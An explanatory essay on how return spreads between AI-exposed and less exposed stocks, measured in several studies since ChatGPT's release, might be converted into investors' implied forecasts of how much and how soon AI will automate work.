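# What Return Spreads Between AI-Exposed and Other Stocks Imply About Expected Automation

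## What a return spread is and how it could reveal a forecast

A return spread is the return on one group of shares minus the return on another over the same period. Financial economists have long used such spreads to study how news affects companies, and some have applied the method to artificial intelligence (AI) since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. They rank companies by AI exposure, meaning how strongly they expect AI to affect each one, and compare the returns of the most and least exposed. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that shares in the most exposed American companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

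If the shares of AI-exposed companies rise 5% more than others, that 5% difference is a return spread. It could help reveal what investors now believe about automation, because they have money at stake and share prices pool their guesses. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) contains an early version of this idea. If investors expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any work a person can, then shares in companies it could replace should be cheap and shares in companies that own or complement it should be expensive. But a spread only measures how the value of some companies changed relative to others, so inferring a belief about work from it takes several steps, starting with what a share price contains.

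### A share price as a forecast

Whoever owns a share owns a claim on a stream of payments. In the standard theory, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013) lays out as background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, the price equals the expected value of all future dividends, each discounted to a value today. A dividend is the part of its profit that a company pays out. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which investors reduce the value of future money, and it allows both for the wait and for the risk. If next year's dividend is d, dividends grow at a steady rate g and the discount rate is R, the whole sum collapses into the Gordon formula:

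P = d / (R − g)

Suppose investors expect a company to pay a dividend of $4 a share next year and to raise it by 3% a year after that. At a discount rate of 7%, the share is worth 4 / (0.07 − 0.03), or $100. News about AI then moves the price to $105. Any of three changes would produce that price. Investors may have concluded that every future dividend will be 5% larger, starting with $4.20 next year. They may have kept their forecast of next year's dividend and raised their forecast of growth from 3% to 3.19%. Or they may have kept all their dividend forecasts and lowered the discount rate from 7% to 6.81%.

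Because of this ambiguity, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies government bonds. A bond's payments are fixed, so, default aside, its price changes only when discounting changes, whereas a share price also changes with news about profits.

Comparing two groups of shares removes some of the effect of changes in the discount rate, but not all of it. If the discount rate falls for every company and both groups have the same growth prospects, both rise by the same percentage and the spread stays at zero. But suppose the exposed companies' dividends grow 5% a year and the others' grow 3%. More of the exposed companies' value then lies in the distant future, so the same fall in the discount rate, from 7% to 6.81%, raises their shares by about 10.5% and the others by 5%. The spread is then more than 5 percentage points, even though no one has learned anything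 about AI.

### From a ranking of companies to a spread

To measure a spread, researchers usually sort companies by exposure and divide the list into fifths. They then calculate the return on a long-short portfolio, which buys the most exposed fifth and sells the least exposed fifth short. Selling a share short means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, so the seller gains if the price falls. Eisfeldt and Schubert's version, the "Artificial Minus Human" portfolio, buys the companies whose work AI could help with most and shorts those whose work AI could help with least.

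With $100 on each side, the portfolio earns $5 if the exposed shares rise 3% while the others fall 2%. It also earns $5 if the exposed shares fall 10% and the others fall 15%. Anything that moves all shares equally cancels out, which is useful when interest rates, elections and other events are moving prices in the same fortnight. For the same reason, the spread alone cannot show whether investors think AI is good for companies in general.

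Researchers decide which companies count as exposed in two ways. One is to score the tasks in each occupation by whether AI could make them much quicker, then average the scores over the people a company employs. The other uses stock prices. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate how far each company's share price moves with growth in the actual use of AI models, after allowing for the market as a whole. When they converted these company scores into occupation scores, existing task-based scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation. A reader can therefore learn little from a spread between "AI-exposed" and other stocks without knowing which method was used to rank the companies.

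The task-based ranking also doesn't show whether exposure helps or hurts. Gregor Schubert, in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), stressed that exposure isn't necessarily bad for workers, since a tool that takes over someone's note-taking may make that person more valuable, while one that takes over the core of the job may not. Exposure isn't necessarily good for shareholders either. Eisfeldt and colleagues write that an exposed company might earn more because AI may replace labour at lower cost or make its existing labour more productive, but might earn less because new competitors could use the same tools to displace it. The 2023 argument about AGI was that replaceable companies would be among the losers, yet exposed companies gained on average after ChatGPT's release. So even the direction of a spread needs interpreting. A positive spread suggests that investors expect exposed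 companies to keep some of the savings from automation (the retained share), but a small one could mean either little automation or large savings that go to workers, customers or AI suppliers.

### Unexpected returns and required returns

A high return can have two causes, which push the price in opposite directions. One is a repricing, a one-time change in the price that happens when investors revise their forecast of profits or their discount rate. When good news raises the price of the share in the example from $100 to $105, its holder earns an unexpected 5%.

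The other cause is a risk premium, the extra average return investors require for holding a stock that does badly when they can least afford it. Suppose investors decide the share carries this risk and require 8% a year instead of 7%. The same dividends return 8% only if the price falls from $100 to 4 / (0.08 − 0.03), or $80. The current holder loses a fifth of the investment at once, while those who buy at $80 earn the higher return gradually. Good news raises today's price and a higher required return lowers it, but average past returns over a few years may be high in either case.

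Environmental investments show that high realized returns can coincide with low expected returns. Shares and bonds with good environmental credentials did very well for some years. *Dissecting Green Returns* (Taylor, Pastor and Stambaugh, 2022) found that concern about the climate had strengthened more than investors expected, which pushed green prices up. After removing the effect of such shocks, the paper estimated that green stocks had lower expected returns than the stocks of polluting companies. Similarly, German green bonds outperformed otherwise similar conventional bonds, even though the conventional bonds had higher yields throughout.

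Nearly all of the 5% spread in the two weeks after ChatGPT must be something other than a steady reward for risk. A premium of 5% a year, already substantial, would add only about 0.2% over two weeks, and if investors required 5% every two weeks, the portfolio would have to return more than 250% a year. A reward for risk is harder to rule out over longer samples. Borri and colleagues average weekly returns over about two years. They acknowledge that their spread could reflect changing forecasts, as investors repeatedly revised their views about which companies AI will help and which it will displace, or could be compensation for bearing AI risk.

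### A change in belief, not its level

An event study looks at prices just before and just after a piece of news. In a well-functioning market, prices adjust quickly to public news and then have no reason to drift. In one example that the Academy reproduces, 88 American companies announced that they would start paying dividends. Their shares rose by about 5% around the announcement, relative to what the market's movement would predict, and showed no significant trend afterwards. *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013), the Academy's account for general readers, explains why: if investors could foresee a further rise, their buying would raise the price immediately.

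What comes out of such a study is a difference between two expectations. In the notation of Andrews and Farboodi, slightly simplified,

change in price ≈ E_after[discounted payments] − E_before[discounted payments]

where E stands for the expected value given what investors know at the time. Whatever investors already believed appears in both terms and drops out.

Suppose a share will be worth $150 if AI automates much of the company's work and $100 if it does not, so that each percentage point of probability adds 50 cents to the price. If investors had never considered the possibility and now give it a 10% chance, the price rises 5%, from $100 to $105. If they had put the chance at 70% and now put it at 83.5%, the price also rises 5%, from $135 to $141.75. A 5% rise is therefore consistent with investors thinking widespread automation is very unlikely or more likely than not. If they were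 already certain of it, even a very impressive demonstration of AI would leave the price at $150.

A small reaction to a new model is therefore weak evidence of scepticism. Schubert said the exposed shares jumped when ChatGPT came out and again in 2023 with GPT-4, the next major model, but added that at some point such progress becomes "priced in and anticipated". The same effect is easier to see on forecasting sites, because they show the probability itself. On Metaculus, where members of the public post probabilities, the forecast that AI would match human intelligence before 2040 had passed 95% by the autumn of 2023, according to Andrews and Farboodi, so no later release could raise it much.

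One remedy is to estimate the earlier belief from another source. *How Prediction Markets can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) combines event studies with prediction markets. The price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and nothing otherwise, is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event, so a researcher can use it to judge how surprising the news was. The method suits elections, which have clear outcomes and dates, but "widespread automation" is much harder to define in a contract. The date of the news can also be uncertain, because AI companies sometimes show a model to outsiders before releasing it, and the market may start to move before the official release date.

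### Speed, extent and transformative AI

A forecast of automation includes at least its extent, which is how much of the cost of human work AI eventually removes, and its speed, which is how soon that reduction arrives. A share price reflects both but does not separate them, because a distant gain is worth less today than an early one. In the example of the $100 share, the price should rise 5% if dividends will be 5% higher from next year on. It should also rise 5% if dividends will stay as forecast for ten years and then be 7.3% higher permanently, or stay as forecast for twenty years and then be 10.7% higher permanently. An investor who expects modest automation soon can therefore agree on the price with one who expects twice as much a generation later.

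Beliefs about how fast AI will advance and where it is going can also move separately. Andrews and Farboodi sorted 30 model releases by whether the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around the date. It moved later around 13 of them, which suggests slower progress. Yet around those 13, the forecast probability that AI would reach human level before 2040 rose three times and fell only once. Both questions concern dates, so this is an imperfect test, but it suggests that a release can disappoint people about one milestone without changing their view of where the technology is going.

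Transformative AI means AI that changes living standards on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether through much faster growth or through catastrophe. Andrews and Farboodi define it similarly, by its effect on consumption or on the risk to human survival. Others define it by what it can do. Caleb Maresca's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes AI that can automate most human labour. The difference matters for interpreting return spreads because AI could do most work while nearly all of the gains went to customers through lower prices. Living standards would then rise sharply while the share prices of exposed companies hardly moved. Spreads reveal even less about the risk of catastrophe. Dividends are worthless after human extinction, so a higher probability of extinction lowers the value of all distant payments together. Andrews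 and Farboodi show that this probability cancels out of the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date.

Economists have drawn three conflicting conclusions from market prices. The first is that investors do not expect transformative AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that the prospect of either rapid growth or disaster would raise long-term interest rates, which were low. Halperin was still asking why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not reflected in interest rates when he spoke in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Modest return spreads would be consistent with this view. The second is that comparisons between stocks are the wrong way to measure what investors expect, because they remove any effect that AI has on all companies alike. The third is that market-wide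 prices and investment already reflect large effects. Wachter and Wachter (2026), for example, infer high expected growth, with great uncertainty around it, from how much large American technology companies are spending on AI.

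## The return spreads measured since ChatGPT

Only a few studies have measured return spreads linked to AI, and they compare different companies over different periods. The earliest covers eleven trading days in 2022. Another averages weekly returns over two years and finds a spread of 0.6% a week, which has to be interpreted in light of what the portfolio held. Otherwise it looks far larger than a one-off 5%.

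### The two weeks after ChatGPT's release

Eisfeldt and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, to classify 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. A task counted as exposed if a worker with a tool like ChatGPT could finish it in half the time or less, at the same quality. The classification also separated tasks that the existing chatbot could already speed up from tasks that would need further software built on top of it. To score each listed company, the researchers estimated which occupations it employs from millions of public employee profiles, such as those on LinkedIn.

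In the newest version, Eisfeldt and colleagues classify 14% of tasks as directly exposed and 22% as indirectly exposed. Average exposure across the 2,518 companies is 35.4%. The exposed tasks are mostly office work, with about 40% of tasks exposed in white-collar occupations, compared with 9% in blue-collar and service occupations. IBM has the highest exposure among the largest American companies.

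*The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) compares stock returns from 30 November 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release, to 14 December. It weights companies by market value, so large ones count for more. The difference in returns between the top and bottom fifths of companies by AI exposure was 0.44% a day. Over eleven trading days that compounds to 4.9%, the source of the rounded 5% figure.

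Many things can move share prices over two weeks, so Eisfeldt and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. One is that exposed companies resemble some other group of stocks that happened to do well. The five-factor model, a standard check, estimates how much of a portfolio's return comes from movements in the whole market and from a tilt towards small, cheap, profitable or slow-investing companies. After that adjustment, the researchers still find a spread of 0.35% a day, or about 3.9% over the window.

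The spread doesn't appear to arise only because companies with exposed workers also sell AI products that attract investors. It remains when Eisfeldt and colleagues compare companies only within the same industry, when they drop the information and professional services sectors, and when they control for four separate measures of how far a company's products involve AI. Industry accounts for only 31% of the differences in exposure between companies, so most of the differences are within industries. The portfolio showed no obvious trend before ChatGPT's release and no reversal afterwards.

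These checks are fairly convincing, but they all concern a single event. Any other news in those two weeks that favoured companies full of office workers would have produced a similar spread, and the test can't be repeated in a later period. The length of the window is also a matter of judgement, which Eisfeldt and colleagues based on how long ChatGPT dominated discussion on Twitter. In their 2023 draft, they also followed the portfolio to the end of March 2023 and found a cumulative return of more than 9%. That longer period includes the release of GPT-4 on 14 March, along with four months of unrelated news. A forecast based on the spread therefore depends on whether it uses the 5% or the 9% figure.

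The average also includes some industries in which exposure seems to have hurt returns. According to the 2023 draft, publishing, information and computing companies gained in the two weeks, while finance and transport companies lost. Within finance, the more exposed companies still did better than the less exposed. Within property and rental, the more exposed companies did significantly worse, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to displace them. Mining and construction showed no significant spread, as one would expect where most work is manual.

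Companies with more data gained more from the same exposure. Schubert told the Atlanta Fed conference that these include companies with large proprietary datasets and those whose staff know how to work with data. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that competition may not remove all of the gains, because a new entrant can use the same AI model but cannot easily copy an established company's records. If they are right, the spread partly measures how well companies can keep their savings, as well as how much work investors expect AI to do.

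Eisfeldt and colleagues' estimate of the return spread has barely changed since their first draft, but their explanation has. In May 2023 they reported about 0.4% a day and took no position on whether AI would replace workers or make them more productive. They still gave 0.4% in November 2023. In March 2024 they reported 0.44% and argued that replacement drives the result. They separated a job's core tasks from its supplemental ones and found that exposure through core tasks had a 75% larger effect on share prices than exposure overall. Employers also cut job advertisements most for the occupations whose core tasks were exposed.

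The newest version, which the *Journal of Finance* has accepted, adds stock analysts' forecasts. Eisfeldt and colleagues find that exposure has only a slight positive relationship with forecast earnings per share but a large one with forecast long-term earnings growth. Analysts seem to have connected exposure with g, the growth rate in the Gordon formula, much more than with next year's dividend. This is evidence that the repricing reflected a change in expected profits, not only in the discount rate. It also suggests that analysts expected most of the benefit to arrive some years later.

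### A weekly spread based on the use of AI

Borri and colleagues use records of paid AI requests instead of judging tasks. The records come from OpenRouter, a service through which customers send requests to more than 400 AI models. They cover 380 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, from January 2024 to April 2026. Weekly use grew over that time from 11.4 billion tokens to 15.6 trillion. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's token use, and its customers probably include unusually many developers.

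The researchers combine weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one index of growth in AI use. Then, for each company, they fit the following equation to the previous 13 weeks:

company's return = a + b × growth in AI use + c × market return + error

The coefficient b is the company's AI exposure, and it is negative if the company's shares tend to do badly in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast.

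The bottom fifth in this study therefore contains companies whose shares fall when AI use accelerates, which may be the companies that investors expect AI to damage, whereas the bottom fifth in the ChatGPT study contains companies whose work AI hardly touches. Thirteen observations are very few for estimating three coefficients, so some companies will land in the top or bottom fifth by chance.

Every week for 108 weeks, from March 2024 to March 2026, the researchers re-estimated b, sorted about 3,400 American companies into new fifths and recorded the following week's returns. On average, the bottom fifth returned 0.16% a week less than a risk-free investment, and the top fifth returned 0.44% more. The three middle fifths fell in order between them. The spread between the top and bottom fifths was 60.4 basis points (0.604 percentage points) a week.

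The t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error, was 2.85, and researchers usually treat values above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19% to 1.02% a week. The spread is 54.5 basis points after the five-factor adjustment and 52.6 after a further adjustment for momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently outperformed to keep doing so. Momentum matters here because companies in the top fifth had already been rising faster.

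More than half of the adjusted spread comes from the bottom fifth, the companies that suffer when AI use grows. They returned 0.32% a week less than the five-factor model predicts, while the top fifth, the companies that benefit, returned 0.22% more. Only the bottom fifth's shortfall is statistically significant at the 5% level.

The spread also depends on company size. When every company counts equally, it falls to 29.3 basis points, and to 22.1 after the five-factor adjustment, with a t-statistic of only 1.43. Borri and colleagues also tested whether the boom in technology shares explains the spread. Allowing for the returns of high-technology companies when estimating exposure reduces it to 48.7 basis points, and allowing for those of semiconductor companies reduces it to 35.0, with a t-statistic of 1.75. So the spread reflects more than the technology boom, although the rise in chip stocks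 may account for some of it.

AppLovin, whose software helps app developers advertise, has the most positive exposure in the S&P 500, and the vaccine maker Moderna has the most negative. Most people would not call either an AI stock. The travel company Expedia is near the top. AMD, which makes chips for AI, is near the bottom, along with the cosmetics company Estée Lauder. The average exposure for high-technology companies is close to zero.

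### What 37% a year would mean

Compounding 0.604% over 52 weeks gives 1.00604^52 − 1, or about 37% a year. This is before trading costs, and it slightly overstates what an investor would have accumulated, because returns that vary from week to week compound to less than a constant return with the same average. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 69% a year.

The portfolio keeps changing its members, so its 37% annual return doesn't mean that AI-exposed companies became 37% more valuable each year relative to the others. Suppose four companies take turns in the top fifth, staying for 13 weeks each. Each company gains 8.1% relative to the bottom fifth while it is there, then loses the whole gain after it leaves. The portfolio earns 37% over the year because it always holds the company that is rising. But three of the four companies end the year where they began, and the fourth is up by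 only 8.1%.

Real companies probably don't lose everything they gain, but the average weekly spread cannot be used to measure how much they keep. Measuring that would require fixing the groups at the start and following the same companies, as the ChatGPT study did for two weeks. The weekly spread measures how well recent sensitivity to AI use predicted the next week's return. An investor could, in theory, have earned it repeatedly, whereas the 5% after ChatGPT's release was available once.

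Borri and colleagues also ran an event study, closer to the earlier one, of 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From the day of a release to five trading days later, stocks of companies with high exposure beat those of companies with low exposure by an average of 1.7%. After adjusting for the five factors and momentum, the gap was 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level. The weekly spread is larger in release weeks but remains in other weeks.

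### Which uses and which countries

OpenRouter's records identify the model and the user behind each request, so the researchers could recalculate exposure using only part of the data. These are the resulting weekly spreads:

| Kind of AI use used to estimate exposure | Weekly spread | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private | 0.516% | 2.52 |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | 0.230% | 1.30 |
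| Regular paying users | 0.445% | 1.72 |
| New users | 0.185% | 0.78 |
| Experienced users | 0.540% | 2.11 |
| Less experienced users | 0.316% | 1.48 |
| Long prompts | 0.477% | 2.16 |
| Short prompts | 0.296% | 1.65 |

In every pair, the more intensive kind of use gives the larger spread. Borri and colleagues conclude that share prices respond mainly to serious work with the most capable models. This is plausible and would make the spread more relevant to automation than one based on casual chatting. But the individual comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. The gap between closed and open-weight models is 0.286 percentage points, which would be only about one standard error if the two estimates were independent. The fact that one estimate is significant and the other is not doesn't establish that they differ. A direct test of the difference might be more precise, because both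 estimates use the same stocks and weeks.

The spread is smaller outside the United States. In other developed markets it averages 10.0 basis points a week (t-statistic 2.52), about a third of the American spread of 29.3. The 29.3 figure is the fair comparison, rather than 60.4, because it counts every company equally, as the foreign portfolios do. In emerging markets the average spread is 5.0 basis points (t-statistic 1.32). Among Chinese shares it is negative and statistically insignificant, even when the researchers use an index of AI use within mainland China. They suggest that the spread is larger where companies and investors are closer to the development of advanced AI.

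Borri and colleagues also examined the kinds of jobs at the exposed companies. They found that occupations involving more persuading, instructing and dealing with people have more positive exposure, while those involving more analysis and mathematics have more negative exposure. This is surprising if exposure means the share of work that AI can do, since analytical office jobs score highly on most task-based measures. One explanation is that investors expect the remaining human work to become more valuable as AI takes over the analysis. But these job characteristics explain at most 11% of the variation in exposure between occupations, so the kind of work people do accounts for little of the movement in share prices.

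### News about the risks of AI

Shen (2026), *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, studies a different kind of exposure, sensitivity to news about the harm AI might do, including to jobs. Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that mention both AI and risk. A topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, grouped their contents into 18 themes. Shen matched 14 of these to the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. This produced daily measures of news in four categories: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

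Shen then estimated how each company's shares move with unexpected changes in each kind of news, and tested whether the more sensitive companies earned different returns afterwards. They did for misinformation news, where a long-short portfolio earned between 0.49% and 0.57% a month after factor adjustments, or about 6% to 7% a year. The relationship was significant in all 30 of the main regressions. The "misinformation" label is misleading, because coverage in this category peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders on AI. Shen therefore interprets the result as a reward for holding companies that do badly when AI policy is uncertain. The return difference was also present before ChatGPT's release.

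Socioeconomic and environmental harm, the category that includes automation, gave no such result. None of the 90 estimates for this category and two others was significant even at the 10% level, and the estimate for this category was positive in some regressions and negative in others.

The measure is too broad to show that investors aren't worried about AI replacing workers. It combines articles about lost jobs with articles about healthcare, the electricity demand of data centres and environmental damage. An article about data centres may be good news for a power company, and one about layoffs may be good news for shareholders of the company cutting its wage bill. Shen suggests that such effects could cancel out. A more basic limitation is that the test measures a risk premium, so it would show no effect if investors confidently expected widespread automation but did not regard the companies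 sensitive to it as especially risky.

### A morning of news about speed

Most of the news behind these spreads is about what AI can do or how much people are using it. News about how soon AI will improve is much rarer. One example came on Saturday 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and slower development of AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI leaders quickly supported the call.

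Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that chip stocks fell when trading resumed on Monday morning. Nvidia fell by more than 3%, Intel, AMD and Marvell by between 5% and 6%, and an index of semiconductor companies by almost 6%. Alphabet rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%, while Amazon fell by about 1.6%.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, offered an explanation. Chipmakers depend on the construction of new data centres. If progress slows, the large technology companies can stop building, keep earning revenue from their existing capacity and save the money they would have spent. A slowdown hurts the companies that sell AI equipment and may help the companies that buy it. A portfolio that treated both as "AI-exposed" would have hidden most of the reaction.

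The gap between the semiconductor index and the average of the three companies that rose was about 7.5 percentage points, larger than the spread in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The two figures aren't really comparable, because nobody ranked these companies in advance, and a few winners picked afterwards tend to show a bigger gap than a fifth of the stock market would. The prices are also from mid-morning, not the close. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected interest rates to rise that week. Such news usually lowers share prices across the market, so it could explain part of the chipmakers' fall, but it less easily explains why Alphabet and Microsoft rose.

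Investors may also have doubted that the slowdown would happen. Luria did, because no company had announced a halt to training. Dan Ives, another analyst, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, their competitors would use the time to catch up. If investors thought a real slowdown was unlikely, the morning's price changes reflect only a small fraction of the effect they expected it to have.

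The reaction's implications for automation are less clear, because sellers and buyers of computing capacity are not the same groups as companies with more and less exposed workers. If investors expect exposed companies to save money by automating, a delay should lower the value of those savings, and the "Artificial Minus Human" portfolio should have lost money that day. Repeating the ChatGPT sort for 14 September would test this.

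| Study | How it groups companies | Period | Spread | One-time change or continuing return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Share of workers' tasks that generative AI could speed up | 30 November to 14 December 2022 | 0.44% a day, almost 5% in total | One-time change |
| Borri and colleagues, weekly portfolios | Sensitivity of share price to growth in AI use, with new groups every week | 108 weeks, March 2024 to March 2026 | 0.604% a week, about 37% a year | Continuing return on a changing set of companies |
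| Borri and colleagues, event study | The same sensitivity, estimated before each release | 29 major model releases, 2024 to 2026 | 1.7% over five trading days; 0.9% after adjustment | Average of 29 one-time changes |
| Shen, misinformation | Sensitivity of share price to news in this category | News from 2016 to 2025 | 0.49% to 0.57% a month after adjustment | Continuing return |
| Shen, socioeconomic and environmental harm | Sensitivity of share price to news in this category | News from 2016 to 2025 | Not reliably different from zero | Test for a continuing return |
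| Roytburg | Three large technology companies against a semiconductor index, with no advance ranking | Morning of 14 September 2026 | About 7.5 percentage points | One-time change, at mid-morning prices |

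## How to convert a return spread into a forecast of automation

Shares of AI-exposed companies rose about 5% more than those of other companies in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. To convert that spread into a forecast of automation, one has to work out how large a saving on labour would raise the value of exposed companies by that much relative to the rest.

Economists usually calculate in the other direction, from what AI can do to what it might save. In *The Economic Value of Generative AI*, Schubert (2026) multiplied each occupation's wage bill by the share of its tasks that AI could help with and by 50%, the productivity gain used to define exposure. The total, which Schubert called very rough, was about $1 trillion a year from the AI models of 2023. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) takes a similar approach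 to the whole economy. Following the economist Daron Acemoglu, it calculates AI's effect on productivity from the share of economic activity that AI affects and the cost saving from adopting it. It estimates that about 42% of jobs are potentially exposed, meaning that generative AI could automate at least half of their activities.

A share price is hard to convert into a forecast of automation, because it also depends on how much of the savings from automation shareholders keep, when those savings arrive and how likely investors think they are.

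### From a saving on wages to a spread

A hypothetical insurer and restaurant chain each pay $300 million a year in wages and earn $100 million in profit. AI can help with work that accounts for 45% of the insurer's wages and 25% of the restaurant chain's, so the insurer spends $135 million a year on exposed work and the restaurant chain spends $75 million.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of exposed work by 20%, which saves the insurer $27 million and the restaurant chain $15 million. If shareholders keep a quarter of the savings, and workers, customers and AI suppliers get the rest, profits rise by $6.75 million (6.75%) at the insurer and $3.75 million (3.75%) at the restaurant chain.

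If the savings are permanent and grow in line with other profits, every future dividend can rise by the same percentages. Under the Gordon formula, share prices rise by those percentages too. The spread between the two companies is 3 percentage points.

Now suppose the savings don't start for ten years. At a discount rate of 7%, with profits growing 3% a year, each year of waiting lowers the value of the savings by about 4%. A ten-year wait leaves 67% of the value, which reduces the spread to 2 points. If investors also think the scenario has a 50% chance, the spread falls to 1 point.

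Multiplying these quantities together gives the conversion formula:

spread = p × θ × c × Δx × (W/Π) × e^(−ρT)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that investors assign to the scenario | 0.5 |
| θ | Retained share, the fraction of the savings that shareholders keep | 0.25 |
| c | Saving on exposed work, as a fraction of its cost | 0.2 |
| Δx | Gap between the two groups in the exposed share of the wage bill | 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2 |
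| W/Π | Ratio of wages to profits | 3 |
| ρ | Discount rate minus the growth rate of profits | 0.04 |
| T | Years until the saving arrives | 10 |

The extent of automation, as a fraction of all labour costs, is c (the fraction AI saves on exposed work) times the exposed share of the whole wage bill. If AI saves 20% on exposed work, and that work makes up 35% of the wage bill, AI removes 7% of labour costs.

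T reflects the speed of automation. Companies will adopt AI gradually, so T is best understood as a summary of when the savings arrive. For example, at a ρ of 4%, savings that build up steadily over 20 years are worth about as much today as savings that begin in full after 9.3 years.

### Applying the formula to the ChatGPT spread

The spread after ChatGPT's release suits this formula better than the other spreads because the groups of companies stayed fixed, prices changed once, and the exposure score approximates a share of each company's work. The weekly spread that Borri and colleagues measured is unsuitable because its groups change every week. Even their 1.7% spread around model releases has no obvious Δx, since their exposure score isn't a share of a company's work.

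A reasonable value for Δx is 0.2, the difference in average exposure score between the most and least exposed large American companies listed by Eisfeldt and colleagues. The top 15 average 0.45, with IBM the highest at 0.488. The bottom 15, which include McDonald's and Walmart, average 0.25, with Starbucks the lowest at 0.119.

These scores are only a proxy for the exposed share of the wage bill. A task counts as half exposed if AI would need extra software to speed it up, and every worker counts equally, although exposed occupations tend to pay more. Unequal pay may not change the gap much. If exposed work paid 50% more than other work at both kinds of company, exposed shares of 45% and 25% by headcount would become 55% and 33% by wages, and the gap would rise from 0.20 to 0.22.

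The other inputs here are chosen for illustration and are not estimates. Let W/Π be 3 and p be 1, so that investors went from ignoring the scenario to being certain of it. Then

0.05 = θ × c × e^(−ρT) × 0.2 × 3

and θ × c × e^(−ρT) is about 0.083. The table shows several combinations that would produce this number, with ρ at 4%. The last column multiplies the saving by 35.4%, the average exposure of the companies in the newest version of the study, to give a rough extent of automation.

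| Retained share (θ) | Years until the saving arrives (T) | Implied saving on exposed work (c) | Implied saving on all labour costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 8% | 3% |
| 25% | 0 | 33% | 12% |
| 25% | 10 | 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 0 | 83% | 29% |
| 10% | 10 | 124%, which is impossible | none |

The same 5% could therefore mean that investors expected AI to remove 3% of labour costs or 29%. The evidence on what shareholders keep, discussed later, matters more to the answer than a slightly better measurement of the spread.

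The measurement is still imprecise. Besides comparing fifths, Eisfeldt and colleagues estimated how much a company's return rose with its exposure, from one trading day before the release to ten days after. They compared companies within the same industry and removed the effect of market movements. Dividing a spread by Δx gives the corresponding slope, so a 5% spread and a gap of 0.2 give a slope of 0.25. Their estimated slopes range from 0.175 to 0.291, depending on how they control for companies' AI products. With a retained share of 25% and immediate arrival, these slopes imply savings on exposed work of between 23% and 39%.

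Sampling error widens the range much more. The estimate without product controls is 0.288, with a t-statistic of 2.77, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.49, which implies a saving of between 11% and 66%. Uncertainty about W/Π widens the range further. With a ratio of 2 instead of 3, the 33% in the table becomes 50%, and with a ratio of 5 it becomes 20%.

One can also fix c and solve for another variable. Suppose investors expected c to be 50%, the time saving used in the definition of exposure. With Δx at 0.2 and W/Π at 3, the savings would add 30 percentage points more to profits at the exposed companies than at the others. The actual spread was one-sixth of that. Investors may have expected shareholders to keep only a sixth of the savings, or they may have expected shareholders to keep all of them but given the scenario a one-in-six chance. A delay alone could also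 explain the difference, but it would have to last 45 years.

### Where the assumptions could fail

The formula holds only if the savings are permanent, but competition may reduce them over time. Suppose shareholders keep the entire saving at first, but it then shrinks by 12% a year relative to other profits. At a ρ of 4%, it would be worth 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12), or 25%, of a permanent saving. A retained share of 25% could therefore describe companies that keep a quarter of their savings forever or companies that keep all of them at first but gradually lose them.

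The formula also leaves out the initial cost of adopting AI. Schubert found that when companies discuss investing in AI on earnings calls, they most often mention hiring outside vendors and consultants, buying computing equipment, building their own models and preparing their data. If shareholders keep 25% of a permanent saving and ρ is 4%, their part is worth a little over six times the total annual saving. An initial outlay of twice the total annual saving would use up about a third of that.

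The assumption that both groups have the same W/Π is more fragile. If the ratios differ, we multiply each group's exposed share by its own ratio and use the difference between the two products in place of Δx × (W/Π). With a ratio of 3 in both groups, the difference is 0.45 × 3 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.6. If the exposed companies instead pay $2 in wages for every dollar of profit and the others pay $4, it is 0.45 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.1, and the exposed companies should do slightly worse than the others, however much AI saves. With those ratios swapped, the difference is 1.3, and the implied saving is less than half what it would be if both ratios were 3.

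Such differences are likely, because the most exposed large companies include Nvidia and Microsoft, which make large profits per employee, while the least exposed include supermarkets and restaurant chains with thin margins. However, Eisfeldt and colleagues found in their 2023 draft that exposed industries employ more people per unit of capital. The ratio of wages to profits can't be inferred from that finding, but researchers could calculate it for each company from its accounts and payroll data. Comparing companies within industries, as the slope estimates do, should reduce the problem.

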